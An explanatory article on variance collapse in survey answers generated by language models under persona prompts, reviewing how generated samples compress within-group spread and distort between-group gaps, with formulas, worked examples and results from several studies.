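# Variance collapse in samples generated by language models, and interpolation as a correction

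## Spread, group means and the terms used for lost variety

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Because the continuations resemble what people write, researchers and companies use LLMs to generate samples, such as a thousand survey answers or a file of worked examples for training another model. Variance collapse is a common fault in which the generated answers lie closer together than those of the population they should represent. They usually cluster around each group's average, so the averages can look right while much of the variety around them is missing. One possible correction is interpolation, which makes new samples as weighted averages of existing ones. Whether it can help depends on which part of the spread is missing.

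### How a model draws an answer

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain for non-specialists. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

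$$P(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It then repeats the whole computation for the next token.

$T$ is the temperature, a setting the user can often choose. At $T=1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that as $T$ approaches 0, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token, and that above 1, lower-ranked tokens become more likely. If three possible answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and roughly 47%, 33% and 19% at 2.

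Many systems also use top-p sampling, which *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes. This method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$ and discards the rest. With $p=0.9$, the third answer in the example never appears. A sampling setting can therefore remove from the samples an opinion that one person in ten holds, even if the model gives it the correct probability.

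The scores $z_v$ come from training. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the network until it gives high probability to a huge body of existing text. High probability here means typical rather than correct, a distinction Aboulalaâ (2026) draws in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in part by learning from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the LLM learns to write responses that the second model rates highly. Post-training changes the scores, so it can narrow the range of answers before temperature is applied.

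### Persona prompts and their uses

To get answers from a varied population out of a single model, researchers describe a different person in each request, using what is called a persona prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) prints one in full. It tells the model to role-play a consumer and lists 31 attributes: a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town or small city, 14 years of education, in paid work, three people in the household, coping on her present income, and so on, including 21 lines about how much she values things such as creativity, tradition, adventure or following rules. A question follows about how worried she is by climate change, with five options from "Not at all worried" to "Extremely worried". The model must return one option and nothing else.

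Each of their personas listed the recorded attributes of a real respondent to the European Social Survey. Each request combined one of the 14,000 personas with one of 15 questions, which made 210,000 requests per model.

Shorter prompts are common too. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used a standard persona that gave the model only age, gender, race, education, party identification and ideology. With open models, whose internals are accessible, they drew one answer from the probabilities of the digits that number the options, instead of having the model write an answer. On average, these digits carried more than 99% of the total probability.

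Suchecki and Florès ran one of their two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperature 0. At that setting, asking the same persona again should return nearly the same answer, so any spread in the sample must come from differences between the personas. Their other model, GPT-5-mini, belongs to a series that does not let users set the temperature.

Each set of answers that a model gives under one persona is a synthetic respondent, and a collection of synthetic respondents is a silicon sample. According to Suchecki and Florès, vendors offer silicon samples as a much cheaper and faster substitute for interviewing people, including those whom survey firms struggle to contact; buyers use them to estimate opinion, study markets and test questionnaires.

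The other large use of generated text is in training, where developers generate instructions and model answers and train further models on them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list the use of growing datasets of real and synthetic text among the common practices of leading AI laboratories. Narrowness is a risk here as well. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) analyses a case in which generated examples become so concentrated that the model trained on them performs poorly on the wider range of real ones.

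A survey firm that interviews a 47-year-old Polish woman with this profile gets one of the many answers such women might give. The conditional mean is the average answer of all real people with her profile. It may well be the best single guess about her answer, but 14,000 such guesses have less spread than the answers of 14,000 real people, however good each guess is.

### Within-group and between-group variance

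Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ with mean $\bar y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2$$

and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root, which has the advantage of being in the same units as the answers.

Now let the people belong to groups. Anyone's distance from the overall mean is the sum of two distances, one from the person to the group's mean and one from the group's mean to the overall mean. Square that sum and average it over everybody, and the cross term drops out, because within any group the distances from its own mean average to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

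$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid G)]+\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid G])$$

The first term is the within-group variance, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size. The second is the between-group variance, the variance of the group means. $G$ can be as coarse as political party or as fine as a whole persona. With real people, the within-group term stays large even when the groups are fine. Suchecki and Florès could predict only about 19% of the variance in their human answers from all 31 attributes. The rest was variation among people with the same recorded attributes, along with some noise in the survey answers.

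An invented example helps distinguish the two terms. Two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and each group's answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A model then generates a sample of answers for the same two groups.

| | Human sample | Generated sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group means | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 |
| SD within each group | 15 | 5 |
| Within-group variance | 225 | 25 |
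| Between-group variance | 100 | 100 |
| Total variance | 325 | 125 |
| Share of variance due to group membership | 31% | 80% |
| Members of the second group above 70 | about 25% | about 2% |

Each group mean lies 10 points from the overall mean of 50, so the between-group variance is $10^2=100$ in both samples. Comparing group means would therefore reveal no error in the generated sample. But group membership accounts for four fifths of the variation in that sample, compared with under a third in the real population. Strong views are also much rarer in the generated sample. About 250 of every thousand real members of the second group score above 70, compared with about 23 of every thousand generated members.

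In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents put 22 candidate questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a correlation of 0.71, but agreed with one another more than people do. Such responses may be good enough for a researcher who wants to know which question will draw the higher average, but they do not help one who wants to know how many people hold an extreme view.

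The simplest measure of lost variety is the dispersion ratio, the standard deviation of the generated sample divided by that of the human sample. A ratio below 1 means the generated sample is compressed. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) reports this ratio separately from a fidelity score, which starts at 100 and falls with the share of answers that would have to move for the two distributions to match. It does so because, in a test case, a mildly compressed distribution with a dispersion ratio of 0.89 scored 88 for fidelity, which looks excellent.

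The ratio depends on which standard deviation is used. In the example above, it is 5/15, or 0.33, within each group, but $\sqrt{125/325}$, or 0.62, for the whole sample, because the gap between the groups is unchanged and adds the same variance to both totals.

### Variance collapse and its neighbours

Mode collapse is about repetition. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure it by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide, and divide the model's figure by that of the target population. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse; below 1, the model is over-dispersed, meaning more varied than the people it imitates. (Two long texts almost never match exactly, so for a task like writing code they replace exact matches with a similarity score.)

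The generated sample in the table fails this test too. When answers are rounded to whole numbers, two real members of one group agree about once in 53 tries and two generated ones about once in 18, or about three times as often. But a sample can repeat answers too often without having too little variance, because variance measures how far answers lie from their mean, not how many different answers there are. For example, a generator could answer for the second group with only two numbers, 45 and 75, equally often. The mean would be 60 and the standard deviation 15, exactly as in the human group, so the dispersion ratio would be 1. Yet any two answers would agree half the time, and half the group would score above 70 instead of a quarter.

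In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process over generations of models, each of which learns from data that its predecessors produced. Rare cases disappear first, and later the variance often shrinks substantially as well. But a single model, asked once, can produce the drop from 15 to 5 in the example. Model collapse could begin if somebody trained a new model on those answers, sampled from it, and trained the next one on the result.

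Papers do not use these terms consistently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject, including a variance that tends to zero over successive models and the loss or blurring of real modes, which some authors call mode collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) uses "variance collapse" for shrinkage under recursive training, whereas Özkan uses it for what the table shows, a single sample that is too narrow. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an unrelated effect, the weakening of activations (a network's internal signals) when the weights of two neural networks are averaged.

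Caricature concerns the differences between groups. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed two conditions for it in *CoMPosT*: the simulated answers must be distinguishable from those of an unspecified "person", and they must exaggerate the persona's distinguishing traits at the expense of the topic. When they had GPT-4 answer as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, the responses focused on identity.

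For surveys, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, turned the idea into a number. They measure how far each country's distribution of answers lies from the average of all the countries, and divide the result for the simulated survey by the result for the human one. Above 100% is caricature, and below 100% is flattening. A prompt that named only the country produced between 184% and 501%. A prompt with a detailed profile produced between 14% and 59%, even though it mostly had the best scores on conventional measures of fit within each country. (Its attributes came from a fixed list that took no account of the country, which may explain part of the flattening.)

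In the two-group example, pure flattening would move the means to, say, 48 and 52, and pure caricature would move them to 30 and 70. Both would leave the standard deviation within each group at 15, which is why caricature can occur together with compression. Bang and colleagues found caricature and compression together in simulated American voters. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human one, while the spread within each party was below the human level.

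A check on total variance can miss this combination. If the generated means are 32.7 and 67.3 and the standard deviation within each group is still 5, the between-group variance is 300 and the within-group variance is 25. The total is 325, the same as for the humans, so the dispersion ratio of the whole sample is 1. About 30% of the generated second group scores above 70, which is also close to the human share. But a quarter of the real second group scores below 50, on the other group's side of the scale, compared with about three in ten thousand of the generated second group.

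## How much narrower generated samples are than human ones

Research on silicon samples began with an encouraging result. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, short backstories based on real respondents to American election surveys and had it complete them with a vote for president. They reported that the model's votes followed much the same patterns as the respondents' votes. But the backstories included party and ideology, which together determine most American votes, and the question has only two common answers. A sample can match people on such a question without reproducing how much they differ on others.

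Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?*, chose questions with more room for disagreement. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas with demographic and political traits and rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The overall averages were close to those of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, but the synthetic ratings varied less than the human ones. Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how much each demographic trait shifts the ratings, and 48% of these estimates differed significantly from those based on the human survey.

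### Life satisfaction in 66 countries and territories

Newer models still compress the spread of answers, and *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) measured by how much. The human data come from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey. Each person rated their satisfaction with life as a whole from 1 to 10 and placed their household on a ten-step ladder of incomes in their country. Powdthavee built a text profile of each person from their age, sex, country and about forty other items on matters such as family, religion, trust, recent hardship, work and income. The profiles left out life satisfaction and a closely related question about happiness.

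In September 2026, six models received every profile once and answered with a whole number from 1 to 10. The instruction was to answer as that person "would most likely answer", which calls for a best guess. Even a model with exact information about how much such people vary could reasonably have given the same number for all of them, so the wording probably explains some of the narrowing.

To measure spread within groups, Powdthavee took the standard deviation of satisfaction on each of the ten income steps and averaged them, weighting each by the share of the human sample on that step. The dispersion ratios in the table come from these averages.

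| | Average SD within income steps | Dispersion ratio | Rise in mean satisfaction per step | Change in normalised SD per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 2.168 | 1 | 0.217 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.864 | 0.40 | 0.256 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.898 | 0.41 | 0.262 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.945 | 0.44 | 0.284 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.977 | 0.45 | 0.249 | −0.05 |
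| Gemma 4 31B | 1.021 | 0.47 | 0.239 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.642 | 0.76 | 0.240 | −0.06 |

Five of the six models kept less than half of the human standard deviation. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so GPT-5.6 Luna kept about 16% of the human variance and Gemini about 57%. Some of this difference may come from the settings, because Powdthavee set no temperature for any model and left Gemini's reasoning at the provider's default while switching it off for GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. With only one answer per profile, we also can't tell how much of a model's spread is chance variation between runs of the same profile.

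The slopes in the middle column measure the gaps between groups, which the models slightly widened rather than narrowed. Richer people are more satisfied on average, and every model made that relationship 10% to 31% steeper than it really is.

Among real people, those on low incomes also differ more from one another than those on high incomes. The standard deviation falls by about 0.106 per income step, although it rises again at the very top. In the models' answers it fell by between 0.041 and 0.103, which looks like a weaker pattern but may not be. If two groups have standard deviations of 3 and 2 and a model halves both, the difference between them halves too, even though the first group is still one and a half times as varied as the second. To remove this effect, Powdthavee divided the standard deviation on each step $j$ by the average for the same source $m$ (the humans or one of the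 models):

$$D_{jm}=\frac{\mathrm{SD}_{jm}}{\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k\,\mathrm{SD}_{km}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the human sample on step $k$. A value of 1.45 means people on that step are 45% more varied than the source's average. The last column of the table shows how $D$ changes from one step to the next. Claude and DeepSeek almost exactly matched the human slope. The other four had steeper slopes, so they exaggerated the contrast between poor and rich.

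Claude's values were about 1.58 on the lowest step, 0.83 on the seventh and 1.22 on the highest, compared with 1.45, 0.85 and 1.00 for the humans. Converted back into points, these values give dispersion ratios of roughly 0.45, 0.40 and 0.51. So the compression was nearly proportional, but a statistical test rejected an exact match with the human profile for all six models.

The same held for some other groups. In the human data, the standard deviation of satisfaction was 1.25 times as large for unemployed people as for employed people, and the models' ratios ranged from 1.12 to 1.38. For people who feel little control over their lives compared with those who feel a lot, the human ratio was 1.45 and the models' ranged from 1.22 to 1.84. A researcher could use these samples to find where satisfaction varies most, but not to estimate how many people are very dissatisfied, because the models'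 shares of very low and very high scores were often wrong. The models also did less well across the 65 countries, where the rank correlation between human and model slopes was between 0.54 and 0.80.

The surviving pattern might arise because the model learned from published research that satisfaction varies more among the poor, and applies this whenever a profile states a low income. To test this, Powdthavee took 2,000 of the respondents, 200 from each income step, and gave Claude ten versions of each profile that differed only in the stated income. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per step, so the model did react to income. But the normalised standard deviation did not fall as the stated income rose. Its slope was −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.004), and its values formed a shallow U with ends about 21% above the lowest point.

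In a second version of the experiment, Powdthavee removed income from the profiles and then sorted the answers by the respondents' real incomes. Claude's slope barely changed, from −0.055 to −0.054. Gemini's and DeepSeek's slopes became somewhat flatter but stayed negative, so most of the pattern must come from the rest of the profile. Poorer people's profiles probably differ more in things that are related to satisfaction, which leads to more varied guesses. Ordinary regression models trained on real satisfaction scores also showed low spread and a roughly correct income pattern, which is what we would expect if each generated answer is close to the average for people with that profile.

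### Twins built from 500 answers

If the surviving spread comes from differences between profiles, longer profiles might restore more of it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with digital twins, personas that each copy one real person in detail. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters on demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other topics. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked them and their twins the same questions. The studies had 164 preregistered outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or likelihood of applying for a job, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study.

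The twins' standard deviation was lower than the humans' for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and for 140 of those the difference was significant even after a strict correction for the number of tests. These figures describe the whole sample for each outcome, so they combine spread within groups with gaps between them. The twins' average also differed significantly from the human average for 105 outcomes. The typical difference was 0.35 human standard deviations, about the error to expect when estimating the average by interviewing ten people at random.

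Peng and colleagues also tested how much the extra information helped by comparing the full twins with personas that had only 14 demographic attributes, an "empty" persona with no personal information, and random answers. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the generated one, measured as a share of the scale. The correlation is calculated across people, so it shows how closely their order in the generated sample matches their real order.

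| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about each person improved the ordering but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic personas might give 3 for both. Full twins might give 3 and 5, which gets both the order and the gap right, but each answer is still one point off.

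On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the empty persona (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of their human originals (0.252), and closest to those of the demographic personas (0.132). Peng and colleagues conclude that the model shrinks individuals towards its default answer and uses demographics for the rest. The distances alone are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two narrow samples with similar averages will be closer to each other than either is to a wide one. This problem does not affect the lower standard deviations or the tiny gain in accuracy over demographic personas.

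Peng and colleagues also tried several temperatures and replaced GPT-4.1, their main model, with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the correlation improved little. The highest they reached was 0.232, with GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.

In some studies the questions had correct answers, and the twins got nearly all of them right. Real people get such questions wrong in different ways, so a sample in which everyone is right has lost that variation, however detailed the personas are. Özkan found a similar convergence in questions about choices. When separately prompted characters each picked an option, they converged on one in 85% of cases, usually the one that looked most rational. Even on a question about food preferences, which has no correct answer, 96% of the characters chose the same option. Yet the same model produced a varied distribution when Özkan asked it,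 in a single request, how the whole population would divide.

### Missing combinations of answers

A standard deviation measures the spread of answers to one question, so a sample could have the right spread on every question and still lack most of the combinations of answers that real people give. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a personality questionnaire of 44 statements, each rated from 1 to 5, which makes each respondent a point in a 44-dimensional space. They wrote 1,144 personas from combinations of 26 attributes, gave them to eight models, and compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 real Americans.

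Their first measure is coverage. Around each real person $x_j$ they draw a ball that reaches as far as that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour, a distance $r_k(x_j)$. Coverage is the share of the $N_h$ balls that contain at least one generated respondent:

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{dist}(x_j,X_g)\le r_k(x_j)\right]$$

where $X_g$ is the generated sample and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

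The second measure, the Hopkins statistic, detects clumping. It compares the distances $u_t$ from random points in the space to the nearest generated respondent with the distances $w_t$ from generated respondents to their own nearest neighbours:

$$H=\frac{\sum_t u_t}{\sum_t u_t+\sum_t w_t}$$

If the respondents are scattered at random, the two kinds of distance are similar and $H$ is about 0.5. If they form tight clusters, most random points fall far from any respondent, and $H$ approaches 1.

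Finally, Xiao and colleagues estimate the sample's effective number of dimensions from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. This third measure is necessary because a single line winding through the human sample could pass through most of the balls. In their illustration, such a line reaches a coverage of 0.89.

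The humans had a Hopkins statistic of 0.57 and used about 14.4 dimensions. Seven of the eight models were more clumped, with Hopkins statistics of 0.65 to 0.91, and used only 4.6 to 7.3 dimensions. Xiao and colleagues describe the models' samples as a few piles near the human centre, with the tails empty. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80, and the model with the best coverage, Qwen3-4B, used half as many dimensions as the humans. A larger sample did not solve the problem, since the human figures levelled off quickly as the number of personas rose from 50 to 1,100, while the models' figures grew slowly and stayed far below.

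The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, is a role-play product that looked better than the rest on two of the measures. Its samples had a Hopkins statistic of 0.50 and used 22.3 dimensions, more than the human samples did. But its coverage was 0.06, the lowest of all, which means that its answers varied a lot but almost none were close to any real person's.

Xiao and colleagues count how many of the five options a sample effectively uses on each question. If $p_c$ is the share of respondents who choose option $c$, the count is $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, which is 5 when all options are equally common and 1 when everybody agrees. The human average was 3.69. The average for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on characters from literature, was 1.36, because 83.7% of its answers were the middle option. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 3.36, so the fine-tuning had made the sample narrower.

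Each persona also included a level (high, neutral or low) for each of five personality traits. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between the high and low groups with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Every model that reliably ranked high personas above low ones had an average $d$ above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Human groups, such as men and women, usually differ on these traits by a $d$ of 0.1 to 0.5.

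That comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody sorts men and women by the trait being measured. A closer human equivalent would be to rank people by their own scores and compare the top third with the bottom third. For a normally distributed trait this gives a $d$ of about 4.1, so the values of 4.1 and 4.2 that two of the models reached are unremarkable. A value of 13.7 is still far too high. Two means on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, so a $d$ of 13.7 requires a standard deviation of less than 0.3 within each group. The exaggerated difference between the groups is therefore also evidence of compression within them.

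These results may not generalize, because most of the models tested were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a leading general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Powdthavee's results cover newer and larger models, but only on one question.

### Gaps between groups that shrink or grow

Nearly all of these measurements show less variation within groups than among people, but the differences between groups are less predictable. Bang and colleagues simulated American voters with seven combinations of model and survey. The standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the human value. Because the parties were also further apart than in the human data, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance as it does among people. The GPT model produced both the least variation within parties and the widest gap between them. In its answers, a simulated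 voter's view on one area of policy also predicted their view on another 4.65 times as strongly as in the human sample.

According to the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, earlier research, including some of its own, shows that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly in Pew's own test, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter on overall accuracy, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), describes both distortions in the synthetic respondents, which tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

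By contrast, *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that the models flattened group differences in two American surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. The paper suggests that Pew's result might differ because Pew drew one answer per respondent, which can make an attitude that is merely common in a group appear nearly unanimous.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under every persona from one group and 40% under every persona from another. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 20 percentage points. Drawing one answer per persona at a temperature of 1 gives the same gap on average. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares become 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. At a temperature of 0, everybody in the first group answers yes and everybody in the second answers no, so the gap is 100 points and neither group has any internal disagreement. The same model can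 therefore seem to understate the differences between groups or exaggerate them, depending on how a researcher collects its answers.

The effect also bears on Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP), the measure Chae and colleagues use for differences between countries. Let $p_{c,q}$ be the distribution of answers to question $q$ in country $c$, and $\bar p_q$ the average of these distributions over all countries, each with equal weight. For a set of countries $C$ and questions $Q$, cultural divergence (CD) is the average distance between the two:

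$$\mathrm{CD}=\frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{c\in C}D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_{c,q}\,\|\,\bar p_q),\qquad \mathrm{CDP}=\frac{\mathrm{CD}_{\text{synthetic}}}{\mathrm{CD}_{\text{human}}}$$

The distance $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Chae and colleagues tested four open models on six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and on a 50-item personality test in three, simulating 300 respondents per country. Prompts that named only the country gave the caricatured results, up to 501%, and prompts with detailed profiles gave the flattened ones, down to 14%. A third method came closer to 100%, with results between 44% and 99%. It assigned one-line character sketches to countries and had a model expand each into a profile.

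The model received the same country-only prompt for all 300 respondents in a country, so their answers could differ only through random sampling. This may partly explain why the figures were so high. In the two-group example, if the groups went from 60% and 40% to unanimous but opposite answers, the cultural divergence would grow more than fortyfold, even with no change in the model's underlying probabilities. A CDP above 100% can therefore come from reduced variation within each country as well as from country averages that are too far apart.

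Such errors would barely affect the usual measures of fit. Chae and colleagues took the human answers to the World Values Survey and moved every country 20% of the way towards the common average. This left only 62% of the cultural divergence, but the resulting error was just 0.5% of a typical model's, measured against each country's real answers. CDP, however, measures only how far apart countries are, not which way they differ, so it would stay the same if two countries swapped places.

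*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) uses data from ten surveys in the United States and Canada to test whether models reproduce the differences between the right groups. The study gave three leading models persona prompts for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and compared the answers on seven topics, including health, crime and technology use. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differ most. On some questions they erased real differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

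Ratto also found that the models' answers for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average, which would leave no gaps between groups. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because it comes from the real survey, whereas a model has to guess the overall level of opinion as well as the differences. Even so, a user who already has a survey's overall result would get more accurate estimates by assuming it holds for every group than by asking these models how groups differ. The models' errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

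The same model can place groups too far apart on one task and too close together on another. In the personality test, the models that Xiao and colleagues studied gave widely separated answers for high and low personas. When the same personas judged 131 ethical scenarios, their political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. There is no human sample for those scenarios, so people with different politics might also judge many of them alike. But a correction that assumes groups are always too far apart, or always too close together, will be wrong in some of these cases.

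### Samples that keep more of the spread

Compression does not occur with every model and question. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) gave four LLMs the profiles of survey respondents from all 27 EU countries and had the models answer 18 questions about artificial intelligence on four-point scales. The researchers averaged the answers into three indices: general views of AI, its effects on working life, and its use for specific purposes at work, such as recruitment or monitoring. The first index covered 10,935 respondents, and the other two covered 12,583.

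For comparison, they also trained four supervised predictors, conventional machine-learning models that learn from real answers. Each predicted the answers of people outside its training data. The table gives the dispersion ratio for each index.

| | General views | Effects on working life | Specific uses at work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four supervised predictors | 0.48–0.53 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.52–0.55 |
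| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

GPT-4.1 mini kept far more spread than any of the supervised predictors, and its average on general views was only 0.02 points too low. Its distribution on that index was also closer to the human one than those of the other LLMs or the predictors, measured by how far answers would have to move for the two to match. Grok's ratio of 0.97 for effects on working life is nearly perfect, but its average was 0.42 points too low on a scale from 1 to 4. On general views, its answers were more varied than the humans' and again too negative. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also ran GPT, Gemini and Grok at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 instead of 0.5, but this made only a limited difference.

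The LLMs were worse at predicting individuals. On general views, GPT's answers had a correlation of 0.38 with those of the real respondents, compared with 0.52 for the best supervised predictor. But a sample meant to show how opinion is distributed shouldn't be marked down just for guessing individuals less well than a predictor does. A perfect simulator would give each persona an answer drawn at random from those of people with the same profile, so it would reproduce the full spread of answers but often miss the particular person's. If the best predictor had found everything the profiles can reveal, such a simulator's correlation with the real answers would be only 0.52 squared, or about 0.27.

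Two features of the test limit what it can show about spread within groups. The ratios are for the whole sample, so exaggerated gaps between countries or age groups would raise them. Each index also averages several answers, which raises the ratio if a model's answers are too consistent with one another, as Bang and colleagues found for political questions. Averaging partly cancels out people's inconsistencies, which narrows the spread of their scores, but it narrows an overly consistent model's spread less. Suppose five equally varied questions correlate at 0.4 with one another among people but at 0.8 in a model's answers. If the model had a dispersion ratio of 0.67 on every question, its ratio on the index would be 0.85.

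## Why a model gives the typical answer for a group

The four supervised predictors in the European survey on AI learned from real answers, yet their predictions had only about half the spread of those answers. Good predictions normally look like this. Suppose a person has profile $X$ and gives answer $Y$, and somebody who knows only the profile guesses $g$. Averaged over everyone with that profile, the squared error is

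$$\operatorname{E}[(Y-g)^2\mid X]=\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)+\left(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid X]-g\right)^2$$

The first term is the variation among people who share the profile, and no guess can reduce it. The second is zero when $g$ is the conditional mean, so that is the best guess by this measure.

A whole sample of best guesses varies only as much as the conditional means do. The share of human variance that the profile explains is

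$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid X])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

so the guesses have a dispersion ratio of $\sqrt{R^2}$. The 31 attributes that Suchecki and Florès used explained 19.2% of the variance in human answers, which would give a ratio of 0.44. Most personas contain less. According to *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026), the usual ones are short free-text descriptions, small sets of demographic attributes or summaries written by a model. If such a persona explained 5% of the variance, the best guesses would have a ratio of only 0.22.

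A perfect simulator, which draws its answer at random from those of people with the same profile, keeps the full spread but predicts individuals less accurately than the conditional mean, which is the best guess. The average squared difference between the answers of two people with the same profile is $2\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)$, twice the error of the conditional mean. With the human variance set to 1, the error in this example is 0.81 for the conditional mean, 1.62 for the random draw, and 1 for giving everybody the overall average. A perfect simulator would therefore do worse on this test than a model that ignored the persona completely, so choosing models by how closely they match individuals selects against realistic spread.

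Typical answers score well in practice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared LLM predictions of individual people's answers with a baseline that gave everyone the average human answer to the question. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

### A test with 14,000 matched respondents

Because each persona was based on a real person, Suchecki and Florès could check whether the models were giving the typical answer for people with the same attributes or sampling from the range of those people's answers. For each of the 15 questions, they fitted a regression that predicts people's answers from the 31 attributes, and tested it only on people left out of the fitting. They used its predictions to estimate the conditional mean. They then fitted the same kind of regression to each model's answers.

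The table sets the human variance for each question to 1 and averages over the questions. The second and third rows show what the derivation above predicts for a model that always gives the conditional mean and for one that draws a person at random.

| | Variance explained by the persona | Unexplained variance | Total variance | Correlation with the conditional mean | Correlation with the matched person |
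| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Conditional mean | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Random draw | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

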